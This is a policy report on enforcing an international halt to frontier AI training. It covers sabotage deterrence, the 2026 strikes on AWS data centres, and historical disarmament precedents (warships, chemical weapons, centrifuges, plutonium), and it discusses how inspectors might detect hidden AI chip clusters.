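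The draft justifies such force as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. Many lawyers would dispute this, because the charter refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one. Members could consent to the rule by signing, but a country outside the agreement would not have consented to it.

Seizing chips in a hostile country would be much harder than destroying them. To take 100,000 H100s, soldiers would have to hold the site for days while technicians unplugged everything and loaded some 80 lorries. Ending up with the chips would also make the attacker's motives look suspect. Against a strong opponent, sabotage or a missile strike is much more plausible than seizure.

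Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could hold back a race to superintelligence even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that tried to dominate through AI would have to expect rivals to disable its project, first by covert tampering, then by open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and possibly by bombing, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider bombing probably unnecessary. They also argue that burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

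*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such deterrence needs. Rivals must agree on a clear red line and be able to see when someone crosses it, and the state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The paper also raises the question of whether governments could repeat the sabotage as often as necessary. A single successful attack might achieve little, because a state with 100,000 H100s needs only 12 undisturbed days for a large training run.

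### The 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in early March 2026, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. This was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near a site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

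*Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (Moho Amer, 2026) reported that some software services returned within about two days, while more than a dozen others stayed disrupted. The sites recovered far more slowly. Drone activity disrupted Bahrain again later in March, and the whole AWS region there went offline in April. In mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones. It expected to give the next Bahrain update in early 2027.

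The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved elsewhere before the region failed in April. A state training a forbidden model could also resume at another site if it had spare chips and a recent copy of the model. The damage lasted longer than the four months it took to build one frontier data centre, but similar damage would delay a state for the full time only if it had nowhere else to train.

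AWS has not published how many processors the strikes damaged beyond repair. Chips in a building without power or cooling may still work if moved elsewhere. A government that bombed a cluster could therefore see from satellite pictures that the building had burned, but would not know how many usable chips remained. Certified destruction is meant to establish that number.

The attacks may also make any later halt harder to verify, because owners who fear attack may scatter their chips and put them underground. The UAE is considering spreading out its planned AI facilities and putting some underground, according to The Times of Israel. The MIRI draft depends on chips being kept at a small number of visible sites that inspectors can reach easily.

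### How a strike could escalate

Data centres often serve both civilians and armed forces. The March strikes interrupted banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre might also disable military systems, and the government under attack could mistake it for the start of a larger war. If that government retaliated against the attacker's data centres or the chip factories in Taiwan, the conflict might soon extend far beyond the original dispute over one training run.

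Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large AI data centres far from cities. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring remote sites, because many data centres are already near cities and because they expect attackers could probably shut one down without much harm to its surroundings. The experience in the Gulf only partly supports remote sites, since distance protects neighbours from explosions but doesn't help customers who depend on the servers.

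A government might also bomb an ordinary commercial service by mistake, because it may not be able to tell training from inference by power use alone. Fear of being bombed could make a state start a forbidden training run sooner, while it still had working chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that if members doubted they could stop a rule-breaker, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

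What happens to surplus chips beforehand affects how often governments would face this decision. A state that keeps 100,000 H100s switched off in their racks could restart them and complete a 10^26 FLOP run within two to four weeks. Its rivals would have that long to interpret the evidence, try diplomacy and decide whether to attack. If the chips were in a third country, guards there could refuse to release them. If inspectors had already watched the chips being shredded, rivals would have no surplus chips to bomb.

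## What happened when states destroyed, stored or handed over weapons and nuclear equipment?

Over the past century, governments have destroyed, stored and handed over warships, chemical weapons and nuclear equipment. A few famous cases are useful for seeing which step caused trouble and whether it would also cause trouble with chips. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people mostly remember agreements that worked unusually well or failed badly.

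### Battleships after 1922

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end an expensive race to build battleships. It required them to scrap over 1.6 million tons of old and new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*. They kept 1.8 million tons.

The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), divides scrapping into two stages. Once the treaty was in force, the American, British and Japanese navies had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for war by removing or destroying the guns, ammunition and aiming instruments, and either the armour or the engines. Within 18 months they had to sink the ships, break them up or, in a few cases, turn them into targets. A similar schedule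 would suit chips. Operators could disconnect power and network cables within days, and inspectors could supervise the shredding of the chips over the following months.

The treaty had no inspection clause and hardly needed one to check on battleships, which were about 200 metres long and lay in harbours where foreign naval officers and journalists could see whether they were still there. Chips fit in a lorry, so an agreement to remove them couldn't rely on this kind of observation.

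Two other rules are more relevant. The parties could not start building new capital ships for ten years, apart from a few listed exceptions. Without that rule, the navies could have replaced the scrapped ships within a few years, just as today's factories could replace all existing AI chips in little more than a year. The parties also promised not to give or sell a warship to any foreign navy, so they could not transfer surplus ships instead of scrapping them. In a war, they could suspend most of the treaty, but even then they could not turn a ship listed for scrapping back into a warship.

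But the treaty let each country save money by converting two of the ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers, which it still treated as partly experimental. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Carriers had seemed less dangerous than battleships when the treaty was negotiated, but they turned out to be more dangerous. Exempting chips that run finished models carries a similar risk if AI agents on those chips become the main way to develop stronger AI.

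The ships scrapped under the Washington Naval Treaty were permanently gone, but the shipyards and designers remained. The treaty was to run at least until the end of 1936, and any party could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the naval race resumed. Scher and colleagues propose ending an AI halt when certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. This avoids a fixed end date, but the parties could still disagree over whether researchers had met the conditions.

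### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most thorough system for verifying destruction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). American workers destroyed the last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons and production sites within 30 days and submit a plan for destroying them. It may choose its own technology, provided that the result is essentially irreversible. The convention's implementing body, the OPCW, keeps inspectors at each destruction plant while the plant operates. They count the remaining stock, watch the process in person and on cameras, and review the records. When the country has finished, it certifies that it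 has destroyed everything it declared, and the OPCW confirms this.

Inspectors could use almost the same procedure for chips, and the work would go much faster. Destroying the chemical stockpiles took 26 years largely because the work was dangerous, and the convention forbids cheaper methods such as burying the weapons, burning them in open pits or dumping them at sea. Chips contain nothing as dangerous. By the earlier estimate, one machine could shred a million modules in about four months.

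However, the OPCW's total covers only declared weapons. Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and it declared 26 locations. Other countries helped remove and destroy its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors gained access to places he had kept closed. They now suspect more than 100 further sites were linked to the programme, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

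In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some were of the same types used in attacks in 2013 and 2017. By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

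The OPCW had long doubted Syria's declaration, but it could not search freely until the government changed. A country that suspected a rival of hiding chips might have to wait just as long to search for them. Other people may also know where Syria's weapons are. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Military Times that former officials could profit from selling chemical materials to armed groups. Former employees who knew of a hidden chip cluster would have many more potential buyers, because ordinary companies also want chips.

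### Iraq's secret destruction

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN's inspectors, UNSCOM, had the right to go anywhere without notice, interview staff, copy documents and take aerial photographs. They oversaw the elimination of the programmes that Iraq declared, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

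In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had not declared all of its weapons, but claimed to have secretly destroyed the undeclared ones the previous summer. According to an account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had held back 85 operational missiles (it had declared 48), more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it to anyone.

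UNSCOM tried to reconstruct Iraq's destruction of its weapons from fragments, interviews and old photographs. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads or destruction there. Iraq also said it had destroyed some launchers in July, and it coached its staff to support this story until 1997, then changed the date to October. It had planted, moved or removed pieces of destroyed weapons at some sites, and had hidden some tools it was supposed to destroy.

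Other parts of Iraq's account turned out to be true, but after so many false statements the inspectors could not accept the rest on trust. A United Nations report says that UNSCOM had to withdraw earlier favourable conclusions, most of which had relied on Iraq's own declarations. The inspectors never accounted for about 550 shells filled with mustard agent, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had banned weapons. American investigators then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

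The Iraqi case applies to chips better than any other. Inspectors in Iraq could dig up parts of missiles, but the destruction of chips would probably be even harder to prove afterwards, because shredded processors have no readable serial numbers and a smelter leaves only metal. If an AI company shredded its chips on its own to keep them from its government, a foreign rival would have little reason to believe that the company had not handed them over.

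The inspectors' powers in Iraq would be harder to reproduce for AI chips. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that the UN imposed its terms on Iraq after a war, and warns that future inspectors are unlikely to get the same right to go anywhere at any time. The United States and China would certainly not accept from each other the terms imposed on a defeated country, so they would depend more on good records from the start.

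### Iran's stored centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to increase the share of the isotope uranium-235. Moderately enriched uranium can fuel a power station, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. The aim was to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon, at about 12 months.

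In late 2013 Iran had more than 18,000 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. By January 2016 it had cut the number at its main plant in Natanz from over 16,000 to 5,060, and the number at the underground plant in Fordow to 1,044, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. It also removed nearly all of its more advanced machines.

Iran kept these centrifuges in the country and did not have to destroy any of them. It moved many only to another hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously (IAEA (2016)). Iran could take machines out to replace broken ones (Voûte and Lincy (2021), *Beyond the IR-1*). It had a year to move the remaining surplus from Fordow to Natanz, and inspectors confirmed the move on 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline (IAEA (2017)).

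The arrangement lasted as long as Iran wanted to keep the deal. The United States left it in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran announced that it would stop applying the deal's monitoring measures, including the long-term presence of inspectors (IAEA, 2021). Cameras continued recording for a while, but Iran kept the recordings. By September inspectors could not service the equipment or replace its storage media. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021), an American research group, quotes the IAEA's warning that this seriously compromised the agency's ability to track the programme.

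Iran rebuilt quickly, and by August 2021 it had installed 1,044 second-generation IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz in six groups, as many groups as in 2013. Many of these centrifuges had probably come out of storage, though the published totals don't identify individual machines. By November, Iran was running about 2,100 advanced centrifuges of all types, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021).

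The old IR-1s mattered much less. In November 2021 Iran had 6,290 of them installed, just over the 6,104 the deal had allowed, and nearly 10,000 still in storage. It had only a third as many advanced machines as installed IR-1s, but together the advanced machines could enrich about 48% more uranium. Iran had continued to develop them while the deal was in force, partly through permitted tests. The institute concludes that nobody can reverse what Iran learned, and that only a complete stop to centrifuge research would really limit such learning.

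The institute also estimated that if Iran returned to the deal and only stored its advanced centrifuges, its breakout time would probably be five to six months. Restoring the 12-month breakout time would take a further step, such as destroying the centrifuges. This suggests destroying the newest chips first, since each has the computing power of several older ones. It also supports the argument that a halt has to cover research and production as well as existing hardware.

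Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium also shortened its breakout time. By late 2021 it had uranium enriched to nearly 20% and to 60%, and the institute estimated that 650 of the newer IR-6 centrifuges could turn this into enough material for a bomb in about a month. Existing AI models give a similar head start to anyone who builds on them instead of training from scratch, though models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

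In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow. There appears to be no public count of how many of the stored centrifuges survived. Other governments had received a clear warning from the seals and cameras years earlier, but had not agreed on what to do about it.

### Handing things over

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and a larger number of smaller ones. Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Trains took the smaller warheads to Russia by May 1992 and the last of the strategic ones by June 1996. The transfer agreements let Ukrainian observers check that Russia was dismantling them. In return, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders.

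The transfer worked in that Ukraine gave up all its nuclear warheads to Russia and got reactor fuel in return. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so disarming had strengthened Russia's position against Ukraine. Around 2000, Ukraine had also given Russia 11 heavy bombers and more than 500 cruise missiles to pay off gas debts. Ukrainian officials say Russia has since fired some of those missiles at Ukraine, without nuclear warheads. A donor of AI chips may trust the recipient today, but it can't know who will control the chips or want to use them in 20 years.

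The warheads Ukraine handed over to Russia added little to Russia's strength, because Russia already had far more than it needed. Each additional chip lets an AI developer train faster, so whether the recipient is already powerful matters much more with chips than with warheads.

Libya's handover was quicker. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that the country would give up its secret nuclear weapons programme. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, to Tennessee, and a ship took more in March. The IAEA verified what the programme had contained and compared Libya's account with information from the programme's suppliers.

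Much of the Libyan equipment had never worked, and some was still in its packing. The United States had no use for Libya's centrifuges and could keep them locked up permanently, but an American company or agency that received 100,000 working H100s could connect them within weeks and would have good reasons to do so. The Libyan case therefore shows how fast a willing government can ship equipment out, but it is weak evidence of whether a recipient would leave chips unused.

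The overthrow of Gaddafi in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support may have made other governments less willing to give up nuclear programmes as Libya had. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Gaddafi never had a working bomb, so it is uncertain whether keeping the programme would have saved him. But a government that sees computing power as essential to its security would have the same worry about handing over its chips.

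Iran combined storage with a handover. To meet the terms of the 2015 deal, it shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium, according to the Department of Energy (2017). A ship took it to Russia in December 2015, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. Iran could not get the enriched uranium back without Russia's help, but it still had thousands of centrifuges and could make more. By 2021 it had enriched some of its new stock far beyond the deal's limits. The handover delayed Iran only for as long as it took to produce a replacement. The same would be true of a country that shipped out its chips but kept a working chip factory.

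### The plutonium that nobody could agree to destroy

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium left over from the Cold War. The total was enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons (Reif 2016, *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*). Under the final version of the agreement, both countries would start using the plutonium as reactor fuel in 2018, under IAEA monitoring. A reactor consumes some of the plutonium and changes the mix of isotopes in the rest, which makes it less suitable for weapons.

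The American fuel plant in South Carolina ran far over budget. In 2016 the Obama administration decided to abandon it, mix the plutonium with an inert material and bury the mixture in New Mexico. The Department of Energy expected this to cost much less and begin decades sooner.

President Vladimir Putin objected that diluting and burying the plutonium would preserve the "breakout potential", because the United States could dig up the mixture and extract the plutonium again. *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, reproduces his remarks. Dilution also leaves the plutonium's isotopes unchanged. The Department of Energy replied that retrieving the plutonium would be prohibitively difficult and expensive.

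Both arguments were reasonable. Chemists can separate plutonium from other materials, but a government with large stocks of ready plutonium would be very unlikely to do so. The dispute was harder to settle because the agreement barred either country from changing the method alone. Gary Samore, who had worked on arms control in the Obama White House, told RFE/RL that "Putin is right" and that the United States was proposing to modify the agreement.

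Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. Its conditions for resuming went far beyond plutonium, and included an end to American sanctions and fewer American troops in eastern Europe. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) argues that Russia didn't really care about the plutonium, but did care that the United States had disregarded a binding obligation. It adds that neither country needs this plutonium for weapons, because both have more than they can use.

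In October 2025 Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) explains that the agreement had never legally been in force because Russia had not officially published its ratification law. A 2016 decree in which Putin promised not to use the plutonium for military purposes still appears to apply, but another decree could revoke it.

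The American plan also changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered an end to most of the dilution and burial. The US Department of Energy is now negotiating with five companies that want to use nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium for reactor fuel or research (US Department of Energy, 2026). Three Democratic members of Congress had warned that giving weapons-usable plutonium to private industry would increase the risk of it reaching rogue states or terrorists (Nilsen, 2026, *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*). The companies would have to submit security plans and accept monitoring.

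Twenty-five years after the agreement, plutonium that one government regarded as dangerous waste has become an asset to another. Stored chips would be even more tempting to reuse, because they need only electricity and a network, while plutonium needs an expensive plant before it can fuel a reactor. A dispute like the one over dilution could also arise over chips, for instance about whether burning out a circuit counts as destruction. The plutonium case suggests that the parties should agree on the approved methods before they start, and test that each one works at scale and at an acceptable cost.

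An earlier agreement on uranium went much better. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tons of highly enriched uranium over 20 years and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations (Dolzikova, 2016), and it finished in 2013. Russia earned billions of dollars, American power companies got fuel, and nobody could use the diluted uranium in a bomb without enriching it again. No similar treatment makes an AI chip unable to train models while keeping it commercially useful. A shredded chip is scrap worth a tiny fraction of its original price, and a chip used only to run finished models can still train new ones.

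### How chips differ from weapons

| Object | Number or amount | Harmless use | What helps inspectors find or measure it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Dozens | Almost none | Size | The 1922 treaty allowed replacement after 20 years |
| Chemical weapons | Millions of munitions | None for filled munitions | Chemical traces | Many leak or degrade over decades |
| Centrifuges | Nearly 20,000 in Iran | Enriching reactor fuel | Uranium particles, once used | Better designs overtake them |
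| Plutonium | 34 tonnes on each side | Reactor fuel, at high cost | Radiation | Remains usable for thousands of years |
| AI chips | About 40 million H100-equivalents | Nearly all everyday AI services | Power use and heat, but only while running | Lose value in a few years but still work |

The largest difference between AI chips and chemical weapons is that the chips have harmless uses. An inspector who finds an undeclared nerve-gas shell has found a violation, because no country may keep one. An inspector who finds an AI chip can't tell whether there is a violation without knowing how many other chips are connected to it and what they compute. Destroying most AI chips would also take away services people use every day, which a ban on chemical weapons does not do. Supporters of destruction therefore can't assume that governments would agree to destroy chips because they agreed to destroy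 nerve gas.

Governments owned the warships, warheads and most of the chemical weapons in these cases, so they could order their armed forces to give them up. But private companies own most AI chips, and a treaty between governments would not settle the claims of those companies and their lenders.

Inspectors have fewer physical clues with chips than with nuclear material. They can detect plutonium by its radiation and find particles of enriched uranium on a surface long after someone has cleaned the room. A chip that is switched off gives off nothing and leaves no trace when someone removes it. Chips are easier to tell apart than batches of plutonium, though, because an inspector can use an advanced chip's cryptographic key to check whether it is the same one the owner declared last year.

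A single leftover chip is nearly harmless, unlike a chemical shell, which can kill many people, but inspectors would need to account for chips about as precisely as for plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, which is 0.02% of 34 tonnes. The 3,200 H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year were also about 0.02% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over time, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, so a count that was precise enough in the first year of a halt might be too rough by the fifth.

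## What if some chips are hidden?

An owner can keep chips out of a halt by leaving them off the register. Tests of declared chips can't reveal this, so inspectors would have to find a building nobody has told them about.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems:

- Preventing escape: nobody may use monitored chips for forbidden work.
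- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip has to go from the factory to a monitored site.
- Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors have to find the existing chips that owners did not declare.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, ask which of these becomes unworkable first as a violation needs less computing power. They expect the first two to remain workable because each has a crude fallback. Operators can cut the power to a monitored site, and governments can halt the few factories that make AI chips. But nobody can cut the power to an undiscovered site, and smaller sites are harder to find. Preventing escape nevertheless gets the most attention in the eight proposals they compared.

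Their analysis leaves politics out. At the start of a halt, a state that expels its inspectors and seizes two million declared chips might be more dangerous than a hidden cluster. But hidden clusters matter more as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenth of the chips would be enough to do the same work after about two years.

### How many chips can anyone trace?

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, using Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had located data centres housing 15% of them and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, describes the same 20.2 million as H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so the figure measures computing capacity rather than the number of physical chips.

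Cottier put the located share of the world's AI computing capacity at 26% at the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rise comes from a wider search. Epoch AI's database began with 13 large American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and Epoch AI now covers 99. If a research group can find nearly half of the world's capacity from mostly public sources, inspectors with legal powers should find considerably more.

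Most of the other half is uncounted rather than deliberately hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, covers the United States best and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

Chips with unknown owners aren't necessarily in a hidden cluster either. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign to a particular company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If 10,000 universities and small companies owned 100 each, that would account for the million without any large cluster.

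Some of the missing chips may not be running anywhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that sellers often record a sale when the hardware reaches a server assembler, before the final customer has it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then. The sales figures also include chips that owners have since retired.

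Others may never have existed. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The roughly 50,000 missing GPUs are mostly newer models, equivalent in computing power to about 111,000 H100s. No court has established that anyone smuggled them.

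Subtracting known chips from a national total won't reveal a hidden cluster while estimates of that total are so rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that Chinese users rent through the cloud. Its 90% range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, a spread 30 times the size of a hidden cluster of 100,000.

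### How could inspectors find a hidden cluster?

Sales records are the natural place to start because they can reveal missing chips before anyone finds the building that holds them. Inspectors can trace serial numbers from the factory to each buyer, then ask the buyer to produce the chips. Smuggling breaks this trail, but one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the AI chips diverted to China, with a range from 10% to 80%. This estimate is little more than an informed guess, since it draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

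Analysts can also look for the building that houses the chips. Epoch AI searches satellite pictures for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Smaller clusters need less distinctive equipment, as this table shows. The descriptions of cooling come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
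|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 32 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, based on a single open study. In that study, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. Even if detection is reliable above 10 megawatts, that threshold is too high to rule out a 10^26 FLOP run, which a cluster of just under 10,000 H100s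 could complete in about four months.

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far easier to see, though how easy depends on how much power its chips use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre with 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts, but they would need only about 85 at the ratio of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has newer American chips. Epoch AI lists a cluster of 100,000 as the world's largest in September 2024, but Colossus 2 is now nearly 15 times that size, so a cluster of 100,000 would stand out less today and could pass for a medium-sized site.

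Electricity records offer independent evidence, since a training cluster draws nearly constant power day and night. However, many innocent customers do too, including smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and other data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors can therefore use the records to decide where to look more closely, provided that the utility cooperates. A government that runs both the utility and the hidden cluster would presumably prevent it from cooperating.

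All these methods work less well against deliberate concealment. A state can disguise a building's purpose or generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, but they cannot rule it out.

Once inspectors suspect a site, they need permission to enter it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, perhaps issued by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. AI chips at military sites would be a particular problem, though *The Closing Window* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

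Insiders may be the best way to find a site that looks ordinary from outside. Building and running a cluster of 100,000 chips takes electricians, network engineers and researchers, and any of them could report it. Scher recommends anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for the rewards. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

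A small secret project has fewer people who might talk, and AI agents could replace many of its researchers. It could also find better algorithms without a big cluster. Scher cites research finding that about half of the algorithmic improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

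### If one state hides 100,000 chips

Suppose one state declares 10 million H100s, and a second declares 2 million but hides another 100,000. The hidden chips are 0.8% of the total at first, but once both states destroy everything they declared, they are the only large cluster left.

The hidden cluster needs 12 days for a 10^26 FLOP training run and 117 days for a 10^27 FLOP run, whatever happens to the other chips. But its owner is now the only government that can train a frontier model, and the first state has no means of catching up.

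However, the 0.8% figure understates the risk from the hidden cluster. During a halt, the 12 million declared chips are in storage or running finished models, so only the hidden cluster is training anything new. The declared chips offset the hidden cluster only if the honest state would be willing to use them in response.

Destruction still achieves something. Before it, the first state could have broken the agreement openly and completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about three hours, and the second could have done so in 14 hours. Afterwards the fastest possible run takes 12 days. Destroying declared chips can never make the world's shortest breakout time longer than that of the largest hidden cluster. If inspectors could rule out hidden clusters above 10,000 H100s, total destruction would guarantee at least 117 days for such a run. If they could rule out only clusters above a million, the number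 that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for, it would guarantee little more than one day. (A single cluster that large would need about a gigawatt, so it would be very hard to miss.)

Total destruction would also make a hidden cluster easier to recognise. Any large group of AI chips would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not need to work out what it was computing. Sellers of the specialised network equipment would have few lawful customers, so a secret order would stand out more. Ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines would still provide some cover.

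### Keeping chips in order to respond

If the first state had stored its 10 million chips, it might be able to overtake the cheat. Suppose it could restart a million of them in two weeks and then complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 12 days. It would finish first if it discovered the hidden run by day 91 of its 117 days. If the hidden run were 10^26 FLOP, the first state would be too late even if it found out on the first day, because restarting the chips would take longer than the run.

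But the same million chips would also let the first state break out without provocation, perhaps because it wrongly suspected the second state of cheating. That risk gives the second state a reason to hide some chips as insurance.

Nuclear strategists have debated a similar dilemma for decades. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that countries give up nuclear weapons but remain able to rebuild them, so that any country that cheated would expect the others to rearm. Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, developed a related idea in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995), in which countries would ban assembled weapons but keep the parts and skills to make them again. Stored chips would be a virtual arsenal of this kind.

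The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a world without nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than one with them. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he imagined a dozen governments with plans to rebuild at the first alarm and to attack each other's weapons plants. The first to finish could threaten the rest, so any serious crisis might start a race to rebuild. The political scientist Charles Glaser also opposed abolition, in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). He argued that a few hidden bombs matter far more to a country with none of its own than to one with hundreds. He also argued that countries that trusted each other enough not to rebuild would have little to fear from each other's existing weapons.

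Both objections also apply to chips. The two-state example has the same problem Glaser described, with different numbers. If the factories survived, Schelling's race could begin even after every declared chip was gone, because every government would want to control the factories first or stop its rivals from doing so.

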